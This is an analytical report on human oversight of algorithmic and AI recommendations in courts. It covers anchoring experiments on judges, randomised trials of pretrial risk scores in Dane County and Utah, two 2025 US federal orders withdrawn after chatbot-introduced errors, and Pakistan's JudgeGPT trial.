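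Courts already have defence lawyers to argue against the prosecutor's number. Englich describes an experiment that the team published in 2005, in which defence lawyers read a rape case and a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. None of them said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor, and several described strategies for opposing him.

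The team then gave each prosecutor's demand, together with the recommendation of a defence lawyer who had seen it, to a new group of judges and prosecutors. This group also gave longer sentences when the prosecutor's demand was higher. In a statistical analysis, most of this effect came through the defence lawyer's recommendation and less came directly from the prosecutor's demand. If one person checks an AI's figure and a second person checks the correction, the AI's figure may anchor the second person even if they never see it.

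Englich and a colleague had experienced judges rate arguments for the defence in the shoplifting case, then gave new participants either the three strongest or the three weakest. The prosecutor's demand still influenced the participants' sentences, but the quality of the arguments did not, even though the participants could tell which were strong. Selective accessibility does not obviously predict this, since good arguments for leniency ought to bring lenient thoughts to mind. Perhaps counterarguments help only when people come up with them themselves, as the car experts did.

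Reviewers of AI output usually have to judge whether an answer is right, and selective accessibility implies that asking this question strengthens the anchor. In one experiment that offers some support, junior lawyers read that a spectator had shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" during a rape trial, and only some of them were told to consider the demand. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite it as evidence that anchoring can disappear when people do not have to evaluate the number. Bystranowski and colleagues list effect sizes of 0.92 and 0.16 for its two parts. But across the whole field, they found no reliable difference between studies that ask people to compare their answer with the anchor and studies that only mention it. It may therefore help reviewers to write down the considerations on both sides before asking whether the AI's number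 is about right, but this advice is tentative.

### What the pooled evidence adds

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 measurements from 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions. The studies had 8,549 participants, including 2,177 legal professionals, a category in which the researchers also counted 244 law students. They analysed two kinds of comparison separately, because a high anchor compared with a low one should produce a bigger gap than an anchor compared with no number at all. Both gaps were substantial:

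| Comparison | All participants | Lay people | Legal professionals | All, corrected for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The figures are values of *d*. Professionals moved slightly less than lay people in both comparisons, but chance could easily explain either difference. The figures suggest that expertise removes at most a small part of the effect, but they do not support the claim that it is useless.

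The last column shows an attempt to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and of researchers not to submit disappointing ones. If small studies with large effects are common and small studies with little or no effect are rare, some studies of the second kind probably went unpublished. A method called trim-and-fill estimates how many are missing and adds them back. Here it added 14 measurements to each group and reduced the average effect by about a third. The correction is rough because such methods work poorly when the true effect differs from study to study, as it clearly does in this field.

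If the true effect is 0.62, the German team's results also look a little lucky. With groups of that size, each of the three sentencing experiments would have had about an even chance of reaching statistical significance, and all three would have reached it only about one time in seven. So the gaps in the first table are probably too large, even if the effect is real. The measurements are also very imprecise. For the random demand, the 95 percent range runs from almost zero to about 1.4.

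Englich also wrote or co-wrote the studies behind 12 of the 37 comparisons between high and low anchors. Independent confirmation would be more reassuring, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the dice experiment. The closest repeat, by Englich and Soder, used the same shoplifter and the same numbers but no dice.

The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that anchoring was among the few effects to hold up well in psychology's replication crisis, with effect sizes two to three times the original ones in a large multi-laboratory project. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a summary of 2,601 measurements from all fields, puts the average effect at 0.83 on a scale almost identical to *d*, and the effect stays large after corrections for publication bias.

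But the same summary reports weaker effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number, when people have an incentive to be accurate, or when they receive help to counter bias. This raises doubts about the dice result, since the experiment used a random number and offered no reward for accuracy. It is less reassuring about AI oversight, because an AI's recommendation is not random and reviewers have good reason to take it seriously.

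Sentencing guidelines restrict how far an anchor can shift a sentence, but they do not remove its influence. Bystranowski and colleagues found that anchors still had a clear effect when participants had to answer within fixed limits.

### Invented cases and real courtrooms

A fair objection is that the lawyers in these experiments read a few pages, heard no witnesses and sent nobody to prison. More detailed materials do not seem to weaken the effect much. In comparisons of high and low anchors, Bystranowski and colleagues found effects of 0.95 with short texts, 0.91 with texts of more than 1,000 words and 0.87 with recordings of mock trials. But even the longest of these was short compared with a real trial.

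Most of the experiments also left out one side of the argument. Imhoff and Nickolaus therefore gave 475 advanced law students a file on a man who found his partner kissing someone else in a bar and killed him with a blow from a bottle. The prosecution demanded either 8 years and 9 months or 12 years and 9 months, and the defence asked for either 2 years and 3 months or 6 years and 3 months. Some students read the prosecution's demand first and others the defence's. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance and did not ask the students whether a demand was too high or too low.

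In the larger experiment, the prosecution's and defence's demands both influenced the sentences, but their order did not. Englich had reported that the prosecutor's advantage disappeared when the defence spoke first, and had suggested that courts reconsider the usual order. The larger experiment does not support that suggestion. Its pattern of answers also suggested that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, rather than all settling in the middle. Showing reviewers a second AI's answer might likewise leave them divided between the two answers, making the average look better than the individual decisions.

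Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that a trained lawyer's demand gives some information about the case, so part of this movement may be sensible. Their experiment used a larger sample than the earlier work and included the advocates it lacked, but it cannot confirm that lawyers follow numbers they know to be meaningless. Its participants were also students, and their answers had no real consequences.

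Only evidence from real cases can answer the objection about consequences. Englich cites two analyses of court files in which judges' sentences closely followed prosecutors' requests. That is weak evidence of anchoring, because prosecutors request longer sentences for worse crimes, and judges would give longer sentences for those crimes even if they ignored the requests.

A famous study of Israeli parole hearings shows how misleading court records can be. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings and found that the share in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges less likely to grant parole.

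Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch will have mostly refusals at the end of a session, whether or not they are hungry. His simulations suggested that the original study overestimated the effect. Breaks may still matter somewhat, but the fall to zero is poor evidence that they do.

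This criticism cannot apply to the dice experiment, where chance decided who saw which number. Researchers studying real sentences need something close to chance, and Bushway, Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl used arithmetic mistakes. Judges in Maryland receive a worksheet with a recommended sentence, which they are free to ignore, and about one worksheet in ten contained a calculation error. Two offenders who should have had the same recommendation therefore sometimes had different ones. If their sentences differ in the same direction, the recommendation is the likely cause, provided that the mistakes are unrelated to other features of the case.

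The mistaken recommendations influenced sentences for drug and violent crimes. For drug crimes, the effect was about half as large as the simple correlation between recommendations and sentences. The rest of the correlation presumably reflects cases in which judge and guideline agreed for the same reasons. Sentences for rarer crimes that were more complicated to sentence depended more on the recommendations, right or wrong. For property crimes, which judges see all the time, the researchers found no evidence that the recommendation itself had any effect. Parole boards may later have counteracted some of the remaining influence, but the evidence for this is tentative.

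The Maryland judges were in nearly the same position as a reviewer of AI output. They saw official recommendations that were usually right, and nothing marked the wrong ones. Following the recommendations was more reasonable than following dice, but the errors still got through.

Information unrelated to the case also affects real sentences. Ouss and Philippe, in *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, found that sentences were three months longer when the verdict came after television coverage of unrelated crimes, though the effect faded quickly. Crime coverage could work like a numerical anchor, by making certain thoughts easier to retrieve. Professional experience seemed to reduce this effect too.

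Experience therefore appears to help more in both sets of court data than in the German experiments. The conflict is sharpest for property crime, because the Maryland researchers found no effect there and the German case involved shoplifting. Practice with that type of case may matter more than years in the profession. The junior lawyers who rolled the dice had little of either, and many of the judges and prosecutors at the conference, who averaged 13 years' experience, may have seldom dealt with shoplifters. The sample of 39 people may also have been too small to give a reliable answer.

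## Bail judges given computer risk scores

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. The anchoring experiments suggest that judges would follow such a score, but the Maryland sentences suggest that judges who handle the same type of case every day might not. Bail hearings are among the most routine court work. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Dane County, Wisconsin, 20 to 40 people usually come before the court in an afternoon, for three to seven minutes each. The county also hosted the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court.

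### What the court sees

Dane County uses the Public Safety Assessment, which researchers developed with money from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. Court staff enter nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal record, and a fixed formula adds up points for them. The formula doesn't use race or gender. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag if the risk of violent crime is high. A second formula, which each area adapts to its own laws and policies, turns the scores and flag into a recommendation.

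A court commissioner's main choice is between a signature bond, which frees people once they sign a promise to return, and cash bail, which frees them only if they deposit a set sum. The commissioner gets a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, reads a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defence may mention a job, a family or years of residence in the county, none of which the formula considers. Commissioners do not have to follow the recommendation, as the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes.

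In the trial reported by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the court received the risk-score printout only if the number was even. Nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The researchers analysed the first cases of 1,891 people arrested in the first year, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

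It is unclear how many people made these decisions. The researchers refer to "the judge", while reports to the county refer to commissioners in the plural, so the results may reflect the habits of very few people. The lawyers on both sides also received the printout, according to a county memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019). Since commissioners usually ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one, some of the score's influence may have come through the lawyers.

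### Agreement with a score the court never saw

Court staff calculated the score in every case, including those where they withheld it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could therefore count how often the judge made the recommended decision without having seen the recommendation:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the score | With the score |
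|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge agreed with the score in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 percent after seeing it. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the score reduced disagreements by a little under a fifth. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, so the 75.5 percent figure doesn't measure how often the judge deferred to the score. Even after seeing the score, the judge rejected 48 percent of the recommendations for cash bail.

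The total number of signature bonds was 705 in both groups, because the score made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others. Griffin, Danser and colleagues found the same pattern over the full 30 months in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the court had the printout, compared with 58 percent when it did not. Greiner and colleagues had also found in the first year's data that bail decisions varied less when the court had the printout. Anchoring on the recommendations would have this effect, but so would a useful guideline.

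### Counting errors when some outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then stays out of trouble, or sets cash bail for someone who would have got into trouble on a signature bond. But once the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Looking only at people who got signature bonds would be misleading, because a judge who gave them to just a few very safe people would seem almost always right, however many others sat in jail unnecessarily.

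The researchers cannot count the needless cash bail orders in either group, but randomisation lets them work out the difference between the groups. Case numbers determined which cases came with the printout, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If more of these people got signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must have received needless cash bail there.

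In the counts for new crimes that Imai and colleagues published, 53.1 percent of cases ended in a signature bond and no new crime when the judge was given the score, compared with 52.4 percent without it. Needless bail must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent of cases. Together, these two kinds of error fell by less than two points, which is within the margin of error of about seven points either way for a simple comparison of groups this size.

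Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between the cases. They found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. A moderate improvement or deterioration is still possible.

The score therefore changed some decisions without measurably changing the number of errors. When a judge switches answers on a yes-or-no question, a wrong decision becomes right or a right one becomes wrong. Appropriate reliance on the score therefore most likely corrected about as many mistakes as over-reliance caused.

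This method assumes that the score can affect people's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That was not quite true in Dane County, because the printout also recommended a level of supervision before trial. The office that supervised people normally followed this recommendation when there was a printout, and staff used their own judgment when there wasn't. Closer or looser supervision may have affected whether people turned up in court.

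Over the full trial, Griffin and colleagues found that 28 percent of people in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the group without it. They found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. Their best guesses are that the score poorly separated risky people from safe ones and that bail hardly deterred anyone. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, a low cash bail. Weak deterrence could explain why crime did not fall, but not why accuracy did not improve, since the accuracy measure depends only on what people would do on a signature bond.

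The county began supplying the score in all eligible cases in January 2020, right after the trial stopped assigning cases, without waiting for any of these results.

### Similar results elsewhere

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see no evidence that judges rely on them too much. (They put agreement in the Dane County group that had the score at 70 percent, but in the trial's own table that is the figure for the group without it.)

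Besides the Dane County trial, the review relies on two large field studies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced a sentencing score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and the score's influence shrank over time. If judges had been growing complacent, its influence would probably have grown. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that they also often overrode the algorithm's recommendations.

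Less rigorous studies have found better results for the scores. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found some reduction in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all of its evidence comes from the United States, and most of the tools are simple statistical formulas. Judges' indifference to a score of 4 out of 6 is weak evidence of how they would treat a chatbot that gives reasons for its answer.

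A second randomised trial, in four Utah counties, is a useful comparison because the judges there decided from the file alone, without hearing any lawyers. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. The judges were much stricter than the same risk score. They set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7 percent of all cases when they had not seen the score, and in 46.1 percent when they had. Their overall agreement with the score, calculated from the published figures, was about 42 percent without seeing it and 48 percent after seeing it.

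The Dane County judge was more lenient than the score and the Utah judges were stricter, but in both places seeing the score raised agreement with it by about six percentage points. That is a much smaller influence than the dice seem to have had on the junior lawyers in Germany. The two can't be compared exactly, because a lawyer choosing a number of months can move part of the way towards an anchor, while a judge choosing between release and bail can only switch or not.

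### Why judges kept their own view

Judges may distrust the score. Greiner and colleagues interviewed a Dane County judge who reviewed bail decisions later in the process. He read the two risk scores and the criminal record on the printout but paid little attention to the recommendation. He also paid little attention to the violence flag, because he did not know how the formula produced it. Few of his colleagues consulted the printout. The commissioners who made the first decision may have taken it more seriously.

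Some distrust of risk scores would be reasonable. One standard measure of a score is how often it ranks a random person who went on to misbehave above a random person who did not. A coin toss would get this right half the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, which got it right between 64 and 73 percent of the time. Those scores help predict misbehavior, but not well enough to settle a case in which the judge also knows that the defendant has just lost his home.

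The score predicts what people will do if released without bail, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change their behaviour. The Utah researchers point out that the score does not show this. Some people will commit another crime either way, and bail might even make matters worse for others. A judge who sets aside a high score because bail seems pointless has not necessarily misunderstood it.

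A different explanation, that judges mostly agree with the score already, fits Dane County but not Utah. In Dane County, the judge made the recommended decision 70 percent of the time without seeing the recommendation. The formula and the lawyers both draw on the person's criminal record, so the printout often added little new information. In Utah, judges disagreed with the score in more than half of the cases and still hardly changed their decisions.

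Judges may also follow the score selectively, as a good reviewer should, but they may not choose the right cases. Imai and colleagues found hints in Dane County that the score made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk, and stricter with high-risk men. In Virginia, how often judges departed from the recommendation varied with the offender's age, marital status, job and race. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences as a result. A judge could have a good reason to consider someone's job, but the racial pattern suggests that some overrides came from bias.

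### When an override is an improvement

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that seeing the recommendation helped the Dane County judge override it correctly. They also found that following the score in every case would have led to more needless bail than the judge's own decisions did, and so would following Llama 3, a language model given the same facts. This seems to support the judge's overrides.

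But the judge may have made fewer errors than the score just by being more lenient. Only about 5 percent of people in the trial went on to commit a violent crime, so on that measure a court that gave everyone a signature bond would be wrong in only about 5 percent of cases. The score recommended cash bail for more than a third of people, so at least 30 percent of its recommendations must have been for needless cash bail. The judge set cash bail for only about a quarter, and so would have made fewer errors even with no better idea of who was dangerous. In signal detection terms, the difference could come entirely from response bias rather than sensitivity.

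On a yes-or-no question, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Suppose that a score gives 1,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong, and that a judge overrides 250. The result depends on which 250 the judge picks:

| Overrides | Errors caught | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 250 at random | 75 | 175 | 400 |
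| 250, half of them justified | 125 | 125 | 300 |
| 250, 60 percent of them justified | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The judge overrides a quarter of the recommendations in each of the last three rows, and so looks equally independent. In the second row this independence adds 100 errors. In the third, the overrides are exactly as accurate as the recommendations they replace, and the court would do just as well without the judge. (This treats needless bail and a preventable crime as equally bad, which many people would dispute.)

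The low deference that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found is reassuring about automation bias, but it shows little about the quality of oversight, because a judge who ignores the score is not checking it.

According to the review, some of the 62 judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct very well. Both groups were using information beyond the score, so a court could not distinguish them by tracking only how often each judge overrode the algorithm.

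## Chatbots in judges' chambers: two withdrawn orders and a trial in Pakistan

A bail judge who receives a risk score has one number to accept or reject, but someone reviewing an order drafted by a chatbot has to check its facts, quotations and reasoning, and a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders containing false statements after their staff had used chatbots. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain and released their replies with a committee press statement, *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

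### Two drafts that skipped review

On June 30, Julien Neals, a district judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. In his letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) lists the errors that the defendants' lawyers found in it. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. It also attributed quotations to earlier court decisions that did not contain them, and it got the outcomes of some earlier cases backwards. The lawyers reported the errors on July 22, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already had a rule against this, but he had never put it in writing.

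Henry Wingate, a district judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order on July 20 in a teachers' union's case against state officials. According to a second letter from Grassley (2025), the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute, included factual claims the record did not support, and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. The defendants objected two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. In August he called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain further. In October, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to help draft the order from public court records.

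Both judges explained the failure in nearly the same words. They said drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but someone had posted an early draft that skipped this process. If so, the two orders show that a review can be skipped, but they provide no evidence about how often reviewers catch false statements, because no reviewer read these drafts.

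These are the judges' own accounts, however, and neither judge explained how an early draft reached the public record or whether he had read it. Grassley had asked both of them to describe the human review each order received before it was issued. Neals's opinion stayed up for three weeks, so apparently nobody in his chambers noticed that it was the wrong draft.

Skipped reviews lower the catch rate, and experiments on reviewers cannot measure this effect. If reviewers read a share *r* of the outputs and catch a share *c* of the errors in them, the whole system catches *r* × *c* of the errors. Chambers that read nine drafts in ten and catch 90 percent of the errors in them will catch only 81 percent overall. The figure would be lower still if hurried drafts are more likely both to skip review and to contain errors.

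In both cases the opposing lawyers caught the errors. They had a reason to look, and they knew what their clients had said and who the parties were. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises anyone who loses a case to check the decision for invented material, since that costs less than an appeal. A person without a lawyer would find this much harder. The Administrative Office of the US Courts told Grassley that it does not systematically track AI incidents in court filings nationally. Nobody can therefore estimate from these two cases how many similar errors are still on the record.

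### Would the new rules have helped?

Neals now has a written ban on using generative AI for research or drafting, and a stricter review process. Wingate has a second law clerk review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft.

Printing the cited cases gives staff a definite task, which seemed to help judges in the earlier experiments, and it exposes invented cases because they can't be printed. But Grassley's list of errors in Wingate's order includes no invented cases, and printouts would not have exposed the wrong parties or the four missing declarations. The second clerk would have had to catch those. The cases cited in Neals's opinion seem to have been real, and only the quotations and results were false, so somebody would have had to read the printouts to catch the errors.

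A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but the intern had broken the law school's strict policy as well as Neals's. Bans also give staff a reason to hide their use of chatbots, and a reviewer who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a passage has less reason to check its quotations. The courts' interim guidance, issued on July 31, after both orders, allows staff to experiment with AI but recommends that they independently verify everything it produces.

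A case in which a judge personally relied on invented material would be better evidence about review itself. *US Judge Withdraws Decision Due to AI-Like Errors in Legal Opinion*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, mentions a possible example. India's Supreme Court threatened legal consequences after discovering that a junior judge in Andhra Pradesh had used fake court orders generated by AI. This time the judge, rather than an assistant, appears to have trusted the material, though that does not prove the judge had read it carefully.

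### How common AI has become in federal chambers

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a survey to 502 federal judges chosen at random from the 1,738 in active service. More than 60 percent of the 112 who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. They used AI most commonly for legal research, and they used tools designed for lawyers, such as those in Westlaw, more than general chatbots like ChatGPT.

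The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error, because judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely than others to answer. The share for the whole sample would be about 14 percent if none of the judges who didn't respond had used AI, and 91 percent if all of them had. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, but it is less certain that most federal judges use AI than the headline figure suggests.

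About a third of the judges allow or encourage AI use in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibit it, and a quarter have no official policy. Almost half said that court administrators had offered them no training on AI. The judges also reported on AI use by their staff, who may not tell them everything. For example, before July 2025, Neals would presumably have reported that nobody in his chambers used ChatGPT.

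### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts

These surveys and letters show that chatbots are being used in courts, but not how they affect judges' work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) tested that in a large randomised trial. Working with Pakistan's judiciary, they built a chatbot called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts, which are badly short of judges. Pakistan has fewer than two per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union.

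JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, the system searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes and adds the ten best-matching passages to the question. The model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it has been given. This design should make invented cases rarer and checking easier, although a model can still misreport a real case, as the CorMedix opinion did.

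The trial included 1,559 judges who had volunteered, about half of all trial judges in Pakistan. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups of very different sizes, because the judicial academy wanted as many judges as possible to get the full programme. The last two columns compare each group's average use of JudgeGPT with that of the group without access:

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
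|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Many judges in the first group had the tool for longer, which exaggerates the gap. But 40 weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those who took the general course.

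The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting. They learned that chatbots invent citations, and they repeatedly checked answers against the sources in exercises. The general course covered legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT.

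Judges who received the targeted training used JudgeGPT relatively more to improve their own writing and summarise documents, and less for open legal questions, which the lecturers had described as especially likely to produce invented answers. This is probably the most useful result for designing human oversight. The training moved judges towards tasks on which errors are easier to catch, since a judge who asks for better grammar knows what the text is supposed to say, and one who pastes in a document can check the summary against it. Changing which tasks judges use AI for is different from making them better at catching errors on any given task, which researchers have also hoped to achieve by training doctors in AI literacy.

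Access to JudgeGPT also raised judges' support for using AI in their work by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, whichever course they had taken. This change could lead judges to correct fewer AI mistakes, as people with more favourable attitudes to AI did in the data-labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues described.

### Are 6.3 percent more cases plausible?

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases in districts where a typical share of the judges had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training. They compared districts with many of the first 487 judges to take this training, in March 2024, to districts with few, before and after the training. They could not compare the three groups in the table because Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, and the available figures end in 2024, before the two smaller groups had started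 their courses.

They found that a district would resolve about 9,239 more cases a year if the share of its judges with training rose from zero to one. In the median district the share was about 0.2, which gives

0.2 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 cases

or 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,200.

Only a fifth of the judges in such a district had the training, so if the other four fifths worked as before, the trained judges must have resolved almost a third more cases each. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, or more than 1,000 in 40 weeks, and sent JudgeGPT just over 200 prompts in that time. One prompt for every five cases seems too few to speed up judges' work that much, unless JudgeGPT mainly shortened the long written judgments that delay all their other work.

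The researchers measured a district's exposure as the share of its judges with access, which raises other doubts. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a database where economists register experiments, a lottery divided the first 979 volunteers into 487 who got access at once and 492 who had to wait. But the share also depended on how many of a district's judges had volunteered, which the lottery did not determine. Districts where more judges volunteered may have been improving anyway. The paper's summary statistics give this share an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot be larger than 1. Either the table describes some other variable or there is a mistake in the data.

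Official figures also vary a lot from year to year. The number of cases that Pakistan's trial courts closed rose by half between 2023 and 2024, so a 6 percent effect could easily be hidden by changes unrelated to AI.

The researchers did run several checks. Districts with many of these judges looked similar beforehand to districts with few, and the estimate stayed positive whichever region they left out. When they reshuffled the assignments at random 1,000 times, they rarely got such a large result. JudgeGPT may well have helped the courts resolve more cases, but the size of the increase is much less certain than 6.3 percent suggests.

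### Appeals and better prose

The appeal rate gives some indication of whether decisions got worse as judges resolved more cases. Litigants filed about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases, and this rate fell by less than 1 percent at the median exposure. If the training had no effect, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 8 times in 100.

Appeals are an indirect sign of quality, because a litigant has to notice an error, believe it matters and have the money to appeal. Even CorMedix, a company represented by a law firm, took three weeks to report the false quotations. Many litigants in Pakistan's trial courts would never look up a precedent that the judge had cited against them. The researchers counted only appeals within the trial courts, because reversals by higher courts can take years.

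They also examined the judges' writing. Mehmood explained in *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) that it was not feasible to have legal experts assess large numbers of judgments, so GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the courses, without being told which came first. It chose the later opinion as the better one about 59 percent of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42 percent for judges without JudgeGPT. This comparison covered only 259 judges, and the difference was only marginally significant.

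Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs to check GPT-5-mini's ratings. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time and with each other 73.0 percent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 percent, so the model's ratings carry some information and are about as reliable as a single lawyer's. But the lawyers and the model were rating clarity, conciseness, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning. An opinion that cites a made-up precedent could score well on all of these unless the rater looked the precedent up. A language model may also rate prose more highly when another language model has polished it, and AI-detection software found more AI text in the opinions of judges who had JudgeGPT.

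One result points the other way. Opinions by judges with the targeted training contained about three fewer references to statutes and precedents than those in the comparison group, which averaged 7.4. The difference was not statistically significant on its own, but a joint test of both groups with JudgeGPT suggested that access to it had affected the number of references. Fewer references might mean more concise writing or weaker legal support.

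The evidence is too weak to support any conclusion about the quality of opinions by judges who had JudgeGPT without the targeted training. Mehmood and colleagues warn in an ethics appendix that access without this training may make opinions worse, but their estimate for this group is positive and extremely imprecise.

### Asking the machine to decide

In the chat records, judges used nearly 60 percent of their JudgeGPT prompts to ask for information about the law. In about a fifth, they gave it a task, such as correcting a draft, for which they had already settled everything of substance. In another fifth, they delegated substantive judicial work by asking it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

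Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most prompts, but a fifth of them handed over work of this kind, which is a lot. Users sent about 378,000 prompts between March 2024 and May 2026, so if that share held throughout, around 75,000 prompts did so. Half of the judges delegated in at most one conversation in eight, while a few delegated in all of their conversations.

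A judge who delegated a question to JudgeGPT did not necessarily follow its answer. Some judges may have decided first and wanted a second opinion, and the researchers classified only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's answers. A judge who asks before forming a view is in a weaker position, because the answer becomes an anchor. Unlike the German lawyers' dice rolls, the answer also comes with reasons and footnotes. Footnotes can help a judge check the answer, but the platform records that the researchers describe cover logins and chats, not whether anyone opened a source.

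Mehmood and colleagues cannot calculate a catch rate or a rate of wrongful overrides because they planted no errors and did not work out which of JudgeGPT's answers were wrong. Planting errors in live cases would be indefensible, since a judge who missed one might send someone to prison. The researchers could have planted them more safely in the course assignments, where the judges were already practising how to verify answers. The researchers have the chat histories and about 4,000 opinions by judges in the trial, so they could still look for false citations in JudgeGPT's answers and count how many reappear in those opinions.

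## Los Angeles debt cases: reviewers who could check the AI's citations

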